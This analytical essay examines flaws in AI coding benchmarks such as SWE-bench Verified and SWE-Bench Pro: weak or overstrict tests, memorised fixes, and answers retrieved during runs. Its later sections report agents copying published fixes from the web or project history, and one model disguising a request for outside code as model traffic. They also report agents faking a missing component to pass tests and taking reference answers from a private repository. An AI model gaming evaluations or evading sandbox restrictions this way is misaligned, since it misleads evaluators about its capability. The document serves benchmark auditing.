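SWE-ABS, which has the same first author as UTBoost, takes a more aggressive approach. In its first stage, GPT-5 uses the issue, the gold patch and the original tests to write a broader set of tests. It then reviews the new tests and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program traces which lines of code the patch affects, and the model adds tests for those that no test has run yet.

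In the second stage, the model writes wrong versions of the gold patch that still pass the original tests. To fix one issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, a file reader had to accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. One wrong version accepted only "NO" and "no", the two spellings used in the tests. Language models vote three times on whether each version behaves differently from the gold patch. The model adds a test to catch any wrong version that passes the new tests, and loosens any new test that an equivalent version fails.

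Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. Resolve rates fell by 14.6 points on average. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

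Most of this effect came from the first batch of new tests, which rejected patches on 190 tasks. Targeting lines that no test had run raised the total to 198, and using the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. This suggests that once a model has written a reasonable set of tests, the remaining weakness is more in what the tests check than in which lines they run.

The researchers also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and the new tests rejected at least one patch on 97 of them. The sample included only tasks that some agent had passed, so this proportion is not directly comparable with 251 of 500. The result still shows that harder tasks do not necessarily have more thorough tests.

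In the first version of the study, two of the researchers classified 100 rejected patches and found 47 with wrong logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. The rest had smaller faults, such as mishandled data types. Yu, Cao and colleagues later revised the main figures to 46 and 29 in their conference slides. By either count, most of the rejected patches seem to have serious faults, but the classification has only categories of error and was not designed to measure how many of the patches were valid.

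### Whether the strengthened tests reject valid fixes

Wu and colleagues point out that running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The drop from 78.8% to 62.2% therefore does not by itself show that the new tests are better. Tests that required an exact copy of the gold patch would lower the score much further.

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that, on 53 of them, some tests enforced details of the gold patch that the issue does not require. One of these tasks involved a crash in pytest, a testing tool, when displaying certain data. The gold patch happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every solution to stay within that limit. The researchers revised or removed such tests before computing their final figures.

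The reported "false-negative rate" of 10.6% is, as Wu and colleagues note, a share of tasks (53 out of 500), so it does not measure how many valid patches the tests reject. A more informative check excludes those 53 tasks, which reduces the rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore depend on tasks whose new tests needed correction, and on how well the researchers corrected them. The other 1,683 are still 15% of all passing patches.

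Older research suggests that tests and human labels can both be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which generated tests rejected 16 of 257 Java patches that people had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of those labels were mistaken and the other six rejections were false alarms.

The newest study, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), tests a stronger model against a much stricter standard. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the tasks in Verified. Other language models then searched for tests that Claude's patch fails and the gold patch passes. Counting every patch with such a test as wrong lowered the resolve rate to 58.2%, because 134 of the 425 passing patches (31.5%) behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one test. Human reviewers in Wang and colleagues' sample could call fewer than a third of such patches definitely wrong, so 31.5% is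 probably well above the true error rate.

| Study | Passing patches on Verified | What counted against a patch | Patches affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | Any difference from the gold patch that PatchDiff found | 260 (29.6%) |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate from manual review | The same 877 | Definitely wrong behaviour | About 11% |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584 on 26 tasks with weak tests | Failing an extra test, with manual review | 92 (15.8%) |
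| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Failing the strengthened tests | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 from Claude Opus 4.8 | Any difference from the gold patch that a test exposed | 134 (31.5%) |

An average of these percentages would mean little because the studies examined different patches and applied different standards. Settling on one number would be overconfident, but a range of one in ten to one in five seems reasonable for the agents of 2024 and 2025.

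### What maintainers would merge

All of these methods use the gold patch as their reference, but a project's maintainers can judge a patch without it. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 95 tasks. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it or request changes and gave their main reason.

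The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they normally would, but without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them not to object to missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. In the main analysis, patches that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected.

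Maintainers do not always agree, even about good code. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five reviewers for each, and all five agreed on only 118. METR measured this noise by mixing in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks received an adjusted score of 50%.

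After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. Maintainers may have recognised some gold patches from their project's history. If this made them more lenient, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing.

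The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not properly fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, more of the rejected patches had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

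METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patch in response to comments before a maintainer merges it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Which rejections are evidence of missing knowledge

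A patch that makes the program do the wrong thing suggests that the agent lacked part of the task knowledge, usually the required behaviour. A clear case from SWE-ABS concerns a button in Django's administration pages that saves a copy of a record. The button required permission to change records, and the issue specified that it should require permission to add them instead. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a patch that required both permissions. The patch passed because the original tests never tried a user who could add records but not change them.

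Even then, the evidence is not conclusive, because an agent may understand a requirement and still write a faulty condition. The evidence is even weaker when the issue does not specify the behaviour, as in the Matplotlib case. The Django password patches provide evidence of intermediate strength. As Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, the issue contains no mention of non-string passwords, but an agent could have inferred the need for a conversion from how environment variables work.

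Ma and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what the code should do, along with each patch. Other language models then checked the specification without seeing the patch or its test results. They rejected 92% of the specifications from tasks the agent failed and 51% of those from tasks it passed. In a related experiment, the most common fault was that a specification covered too little of the behaviour the issue required. Formal specifications are hard to write, so the model may have known more than it expressed. But if these checks are roughly right, the agent often passed a task while giving an incomplete account of the required behaviour.

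A patch rejected for code quality, such as one that repeats code or ignores a project's naming conventions, can still fix the fault for the right reason. The agent may not have known the conventions, but these are not part of the task knowledge. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches, but only the patches that failed to fix the issue or broke other code suggest that the agent misunderstood the issue.

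The counts of wrong patches give a rough estimate of g, the chance of passing without the knowledge. In the SWE-ABS study, 30 agents made 15,000 attempts in total, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If the agents lacked the knowledge in all these failures and in the 2,184 passes that the strengthened tests rejected, but in no other attempts, then g is 2,184 divided by 6,143, or 0.36. The same calculation with Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% wrong patches gives 0.13. Both values are too high if some rejected patches were valid or resulted from slips. They are too low if agents had the knowledge in some failures, or lacked it in some of the remaining passes, for instance because they remembered the published fix.

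## Passes that rest on memory or a found answer

A patch can be fully correct even though the agent never worked out the fault. The issue text may contain the fix, the model may reproduce it from training, or the agent may find the published version during the run, in the project's history or on the web. Stronger tests rarely detect this, because the copied fix is often the developers' own. Such a pass adds to the guess rate g whenever the agent did not understand what it copied.

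### Answers stated in the issue

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined 251 patches that had passed the tests of the full SWE-bench. For 82 of them (32.67%), the issue or its comments spelled out the solution. They found a similar share on Verified.

The figure was probably too high even for standard runs of the time. It includes solutions given in the comments, which Aleithan and colleagues took to be part of the model's input, but the standard set-up provides only the issue text. The figure is also weak evidence about current agents, because the agents of 2024 solved few of the tasks and presumably did best where the issue supplied much of the solution.

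Hints still help. *BenchChecker* (2026), an assessment of bug-fixing benchmarks, describes an issue that suggests raising a `ValueError`, which is what the patch does. Of the 61 bugs that models fixed in this analysis, 35 had reports describing a specific case that triggers the fault. Such a case also makes the bug easier to fix, but it is evidence about the fault, so the agent still has to find the cause.

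It can be hard to tell whether an instruction states a requirement or gives away the answer. In repairing the public Pro tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), engineers applied the rule that instructions must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the gold patch produces it. One task's instructions had specified which block of error-handling code to edit, and the new version specifies only which error the code should report. Leaked solutions were the main defect in 22 of the 731 original tasks, or 3%. The engineers also dismissed 26 suspected leaks, more than they dismissed for any other type of defect.

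### Answers recalled from training

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the February post that ended OpenAI's support for the benchmark, cites faulty tests and contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Version 4.1 was still in development when the task's starting code was written, so the model was drawing on something written later. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on Verified, although OpenAI shows the model's reasoning for only one.

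To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each answer contained beyond what was in the prompt. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts.

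The published examples differ in what they show:

- **GPT-5.2** received part of a sentence from a Django issue, about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and produced the fix's new condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** identified the file and function behind an Astropy issue and quoted the code that the fix changed, including a comment, word for word.
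- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task ID. It returned much of the description and both changed lines of the gold patch, with their line numbers.

The Gemini example is the clearest. The gold patch deletes the lines that Opus quoted, so they were already in the old code, and the question included what the change was meant to stop. The quotation shows a detailed memory of Astropy's source code, and perhaps of where the fix was made, but is weaker evidence that Opus had memorised the solution.

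OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the model put the new condition in the wrong place. Django lets a site identify its users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the function looks for that value before rejecting a login. The gold patch adds the condition after this step, but GPT-5.2 put it before, which would reject anyone logging in with an email address on such a site. The model labeled its patch approximate, and it might have corrected the mistake with the file open. Still, the example shows that a model can recall a line of code but not the reason for its position.

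OpenAI's test measures what a persistent questioner can extract from a model, which may be more than the model uses in an ordinary run. The post does not give the number of tasks with strong contamination. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimate how common recall is on Verified. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and looked for details in its responses that the prompt had not supplied. Every model tested showed such knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is the better measure of memorised answers, because the higher one includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function.

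### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the issue text, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, the best score was 53% in the paper's summary and 56% in its detailed results.

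Some issues mention the file or show an import statement that points to it, so Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison without those issues. They also tested how well models could rewrite a function from memory. For this, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the model to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured how many of the model's five-token sequences also appeared in the developers' fixed version. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.)

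| Source of the tasks | o3: correct file | Claude Opus 4: correct file | Claude Opus 4: overlap with the fixed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 66% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63% | 65% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 47% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 47% | 42% | 13.9% |

Liang and colleagues think the models remember both particular tasks and the benchmark's projects. The figures support the first explanation better than the second. A model that knew these 12 projects well should have kept most of its advantage on their newer issues, but scores on those are only slightly higher than scores on other projects. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since newer issues may also be harder or concern files that developers added or moved after the model's training.

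Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating memory of the fix. They checked whether each rewritten function was more like the faulty version or the fixed one. On Verified, the Claude models' functions were closer to the fixed code by a few percentage points. On the newer issues, with the same instructions, six of the eight models tested wrote functions closer to the faulty code.

In a final test, models saw only the code just before each change and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of faulty and fixed code, because some of these passages may be short enough for a good programmer to guess and the test included no unfamiliar projects for comparison.

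### Answers found during the run

A model that has never seen a fix may still be able to look it up. Dan and colleagues write that the containers for SWE-bench, and later those for SWE-Bench Pro, included project history from after the fix. Agents with internet access can also find the merged pull request online.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. An auditing agent read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without seeing whether each run had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved a known answer. In 57% of the runs, the model had found the merged change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project history. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

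Cursor then reran the benchmark with the later history removed and internet access restricted, and did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in nine programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Resolve rate with access | Resolve rate when sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
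| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor has an interest in this result, because it promotes its own benchmark built from private code. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study. A bigger weakness is that the post gives no error rate for the auditing agent.

How often agents look for answers also varies widely. Jain found that they did so more when the prompt told them to work without stopping. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, the model contacted a code-hosting site in only 32 of 642 runs. The 63% is therefore a result for one model under one set of conditions and should not be applied to published scores in general.

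### Why the score fell by only 14 points

Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks with access, and it had retrieved the fix in about 401 (63%) of those passes. If it could not have solved any of those 401 tasks by itself, it would have kept only the other 236 passes, for a sealed score of 32%.

Instead it scored 73.0%, or about 534 tasks. If all 236 of the unaided passes held up in the sealed run, the agent also solved about 298 of the 401 tasks for which it had previously retrieved the answer, or roughly three in four. A capable agent may look up a fix that it could have derived itself, because looking it up can be less work than diagnosing the fault.

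Dan and colleagues measured this more directly while repairing the Pro tasks. A leading model copied the developers' solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). The loss can be larger for other models. Dan and colleagues also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

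Opus 4.8 could diagnose the faults in some of the tasks that make up the 14 points. On some of the Pro tasks that OpenAI considers broken, the tests reject a sound fix but accept a copy of the developers' fix, so retrieving that copy can help an agent pass even when it already understands the fault. Restricting the internet may also have cut the agent off from ordinary documentation.

The sealed score is the better measure of what the agent can do. A pass in an open run is, by itself, poor evidence that the agent worked anything out on that task. The agent may have learned the cause of the fault from the fix it found. It would then have had the task knowledge when it submitted the patch, but only because someone else had already diagnosed the fault.

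### Expertise and recalled answers

A good reply to some of these worries is that prior knowledge of a library is legitimate expertise. Employers look for developers who already know Django. Someone who has worked on scikit-learn for years could often name the faulty file from the issue alone, and nobody would call that cheating. Likewise, an agent's understanding of a fault still counts if it comes from training.

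This justifies familiarity with a library but not memory of the particular fix. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for when an agent solves a task using information that the evaluation did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real situation. A developer facing a new bug can read the code, its documentation and its history, but cannot see how someone else later fixed the bug. NIST is describing answers found during a run, but the same standard works for memory. A model's knowledge of Django as it was when the user reported the bug is expertise, but anything it knows only because someone has since fixed the bug is a recalled answer, such as `edit_only`.

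Remembering a fix is different in principle from working it out, but the two are hard to tell apart inside a model. If a model was trained on recent versions of Django, its training data contained the repaired functions, perhaps many times, and it may write them that way without any memory of the issue. Recall does not rule out understanding, since a maintainer who remembers a fix will often remember the reason for it. But the agent could have passed with or without that understanding.

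One practical way to tell expertise from recall is to check whether the knowledge helps with the next issue in the same project. Much of the advantage that Liang and colleagues measured looks like recall, because it mostly disappeared on newer issues.

Chen and colleagues tried to make the code itself unfamiliar to the models. They renamed a project's files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions, and rewrote the code around the fault so that it looked different but behaved the same. They also reworded the issue. The resolve rates of four models on Verified tasks fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with the largest drop on a subset chosen for strong signs of leakage. When they tested each change separately on three of the models, renaming lowered resolve rates the most and rewording the issue had almost no effect.

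The extra work went mainly into finding things. On one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch. This looks more like losing expertise than losing a memorised answer, although new names would also make a memorised answer harder to use.

As a control, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues newer than the model. Its resolve rate was 17.27% (19 issues) both with and without the changes, which they take as evidence that the changes do not in themselves make tasks harder. But with so few issues resolved, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of a few points.

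### Remedies and what they leave open

If a benchmark uses issues fixed after a model's training ended, the model cannot recall the fixes, but later models may train on them. An agent may also find a fix by searching during the run, because every SWE-bench task requires a merged fix, which is already public if the project is open source. Benchmark designers can avoid relying on public fixes by writing new tasks. *XRepoSkill* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the 113 tasks in the benchmark DeepSWE (not the model DeepSWE-preview), which do not come from public issue trackers. If the designers publish the solutions, agents may be able to find them and later models may train on them.

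**Private code.** Testing on code that was never public guards against memorised fixes, but it also removes the model's legitimate familiarity with the project. In September 2026, according to Morph's page on SWE-bench Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale AI's rankings, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on tasks from startups' private code. As with GPT-5's earlier results, the gap may arise because the private code is harder to work with. Private benchmarks also tend to be small and hard for outsiders to check. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a best score of 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1, on code licensed from companies, but the benchmark has only ten tasks.

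Using private code doesn't guarantee that the answers are out of reach either. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes a benchmark that the company Superconductor made from its own merged changes. Agents recovered solutions from the project's history and pull requests. During the development of *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark based on collaborative software projects, the agents' login also gave them access to the private repository containing the reference answers, and in rare cases they took the answers from it.

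The evaluator can also delete the project's later history and cut off the network. Epoch AI deletes everything after the date of the original issue and allows no network access. The Center for AI Safety hides the project's history and blocks GitHub's main addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other ways around these restrictions. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model itself. During one of their runs, Gemini disguised a request for outside code as traffic to the model, and the system blocked it.

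Sealing can also lead to new kinds of cheating. Some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one outside their patch and passed the tests. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading, which removes such fakes unless they are part of the patch.

With these controls and the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. It could not have looked up the answers during those runs, but it could have memorised some in training, because the public projects and their fixes are older than the models tested. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that sealing does not prevent this, so the score includes any tasks that Opus 5 passed by remembering the fix.

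## Tests that require what the issue never says

An agent can understand a fault completely, repair it properly and still fail because a hidden test depends on a detail the issue leaves open, such as the name of a new function or the exact wording of an error message. The developer who wrote the test had already chosen that detail, but an agent that sees only the issue and the old code has to guess it. Each such failure is a slip, as defined earlier, and lowers s, the chance that an agent with the knowledge passes.

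### The wording of a warning

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on using language models to spot flawed benchmark tasks, gives a simple example from SWE-bench. Django builds web pages from templates, which use filters to transform or check values. The filter `length_is` checks whether a value has a certain length. The issue is a request to deprecate it in favour of another filter, `length`. A deprecated feature still works, but using it triggers a warning that it will be removed.

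The gold patch makes `length_is` raise a `RemovedInDjango51Warning` with a message that recommends what to use instead. The hidden test checks both the warning's type and the exact text of the message.

A patch fails if its warning differs from the wording in the test, and nothing in the issue determines that wording. An agent could therefore fail despite having all the task knowledge. It could know which function implements the filter, why the filter is redundant, and that old templates must keep working while template authors see a warning. It could run the filter to confirm that the warning appears, and it could probably get the warning's type right too, since Django names such warnings after the release that will drop the feature.

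Human annotators judged the test inadequate for this reason. A language model assessing the same task initially rated the test acceptable. It flagged the problem only when it also had guidelines drawn from earlier human annotations, including one that tests should not impose details the task does not require. The flaw is easy to miss because the test looks reasonable to anyone who has just read the gold patch.

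### The hardest tasks in Verified

OpenAI had screened Verified for this defect in 2024. In February 2026, in the post that ended its support for the benchmark, OpenAI reported a second review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team checked every problem they reported.

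The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforce a particular implementation. In another 26, they check for behaviour that the issue does not mention. The remaining seven have assorted flaws.

One task in the first group comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops with an error while loading the test file. None of the tests in the file run, so the failure doesn't show whether the diagrams now include type hints.

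A task from SymPy is an example of the second group. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function left it out. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task includes only this report. According to OpenAI, models often implement the described fix correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

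The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which were ones o3 often failed. A test that rejects most correct patches makes a model fail often, so this sample will have a much higher share of bad tests than the benchmark as a whole. The 82 tasks with bad tests are 16.4% of the 500 in Verified, and that would be the overall share if the 362 tasks OpenAI did not review were all sound. Some of those may have equally strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy.

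OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human. But Claude Opus 5 later failed only about 20 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 62 of the 82 flawed ones. Either the reviewers were too harsh, or Opus 5 supplied many details that the issues left out. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because OpenAI published the finding without labels for individual tasks, an omission that Ganhotra (2026) criticizes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

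### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro should have had less of this problem, since people had added requirements and function names to its task descriptions. OpenAI recommended it in February as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit of the 731 public tasks.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts, and these then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code ran tests, looked for conventions in neighbouring files that might settle apparent ambiguities, and studied how models had failed. They did this several times per task before a researcher made the final decision. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the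 filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two figures as "about 30%".

The audit sorted the flaws into four kinds, which affect the score in different ways.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt does not specify | A correct patch can fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer | An agent that meets every stated requirement can fail |
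| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | An incomplete patch can pass |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | An agent that follows the instructions can fail |

A Pro task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, is an extreme case of contradiction. Its tests require the operator "is not one of" to return false for the value 3 and a list that contains 5, 3.14159 and 4, even though 3 is not in the list. The project's developers had implemented the operator wrongly and later corrected it, but the benchmark's tests come from the earlier version, so an agent that understands the operator and implements it correctly fails.

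The third flaw, low coverage, raises scores while the others lower them, so "30% broken" does not mean that scores are 30 points too low. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The two reviews agreed on the kind of flaw in only 74% of cases, so the split between flaws that hide knowledge and flaws that inflate scores is less certain than the total. The total is also uncertain, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

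### Rating every task

In both of its audits, OpenAI looked closely only at tasks already under suspicion. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked of every task in Verified and the public part of Pro: would every correct fix that a competent developer could reasonably write from the description pass the fail-to-pass tests? Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered separately on a scale from 1 to 4. They saw the description and the tests, but not the gold patch or the repository. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as overspecified if both models gave it a 3 or a 4, scores which mean at least one reasonable fix would fail.

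Aggarwal and Hu tested these judges on 206 tasks that earlier annotations and results had marked as overspecified or sound. Together, the judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmarks, they flagged 117 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 Pro tasks (35%).

This standard is broader than OpenAI's because a single rejected alternative is enough to flag a task. In one flagged Django task, a date widget crashes when someone submits an enormous year. According to the issue, the widget only has to stop crashing, but the test requires it to return the string "0-0-0". An agent could reasonably make the widget return the submitted values instead, as it already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

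The top 30 submissions to Verified resolved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu changed the tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements that it agreed the description didn't specify. The new tests still had to fail on the old code and accept the gold patch and other patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches that had originally failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 1,331 (61%) now passed.

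Loosening tests lets more patches pass even when the original tests were fair. As a control, the researchers had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the previously failed patches passed. Five tasks accounted for most of these passes. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly failed them. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong in the same way, and Aggarwal and Hu treat their result as an upper bound.

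If all 1,331 patches were correct, the median submission would gain 45 tasks. The averages of 31% and 88% imply that a typical submission fails about 127 of the 500 tasks, so overspecified tests could explain up to about a third of its failures. In dozens of those tasks, the agent may have understood the fault even though its patch failed the tests.

### Specification-oracle gaps

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built an audit on whether a description contains particular information, such as a name. That can be checked as a matter of fact, whereas judging whether a fix is reasonable is partly a matter of opinion. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a program's behaviour is right. Ding uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for a case where passing the tests requires information that the description does not state, such as the name of a constant, the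 path of a module or an exact message.

The audit is a program that analyses tests in five programming languages without running them. For every scored test, it identifies each name, path and literal value that the test depends on and classifies the dependency. The most damaging class consists of names and paths that the description does not state and an agent could not infer. On cases that Ding had held back for checking, 89.2% of the program's findings were correct (precision), and it found 92.9% of the real cases (recall).

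Ding applied it mainly to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of development steps, some of which build on earlier ones. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 contain a test that depends on an unstated name or path that an agent could not infer. Ding then compared 35 published runs by build unit, a portion of a project that compiles together. Units with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

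Some of this difference may reflect difficulty, because code that introduces new names and modules may also be harder to write. Ding isolated the effect of the name by withholding a single hidden name from the developers' own solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. As with `get_annotation`, one missing name prevents a whole group of tests from running, so an agent that chooses a different name will almost always fail the unit, however good the rest of its code is.

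Removing the affected tests shifts agents' scores within particular repositories on SWE-Milestone but hardly changes their ranking, presumably because most agents lose points in the same places. That is reassuring for choosing between agents, but the shared losses still make it hard to tell what any one agent understood.

In Aggarwal and Hu's results, 28 of the 30 leading Verified submissions would change rank, some by ten places, if every regraded pass counted. This appears to conflict with the point above, but neighbouring submissions on that leaderboard typically differ by about one task, so crediting each with several dozen more, some of them undeservedly, would easily change their order.

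How often tests require something the description leaves out seems to depend on how designers make the tasks. In four other benchmarks, Ding found such gaps in a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or language-model summaries, but in almost none where the designers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

### Why the same tests reward memory

In SWE-Milestone, units with a hidden name that an agent could not infer still passed in 19.4% of runs. Some of these cases will be audit errors, since roughly one in ten of the audit program's findings is wrong. In the others, the agent must have produced the right name without an adequate basis in the description or the code. Ding found that the affected tests favour agents that reproduce the original project's names. OpenAI likewise reported evidence that models do better on tasks they saw in training,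 because they have the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. The `edit_only` parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled is an example of such information.

An agent that understands the fault but has never seen the later code will usually fail a test like this, while one that remembers the published fix can pass whether or not it understands the fault. The test therefore lowers s and raises g, the chance of passing without the knowledge, and g can exceed s. Suppose one agent understands every fault but guesses the hidden name only a fifth of the time, while another understands nothing but remembers half of the fixes. The first scores 20% and the second 50%.

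Passing an overspecified test does not prove recall. Aggarwal and Hu note that the agent may instead have guessed the detail or inferred it from the repository, and their checks offer some support for this. The judges flagged four tasks that earlier evidence had marked as sound, because the tests require details such as a fixed list order or an exact error message. Nearly all of the top submissions pass these tasks, with patches that differ from one another. A model that has read a lot of code will often make the choice most developers would make, which is a simpler explanation than all of them having memorised the relevant detail, though that is also possible.

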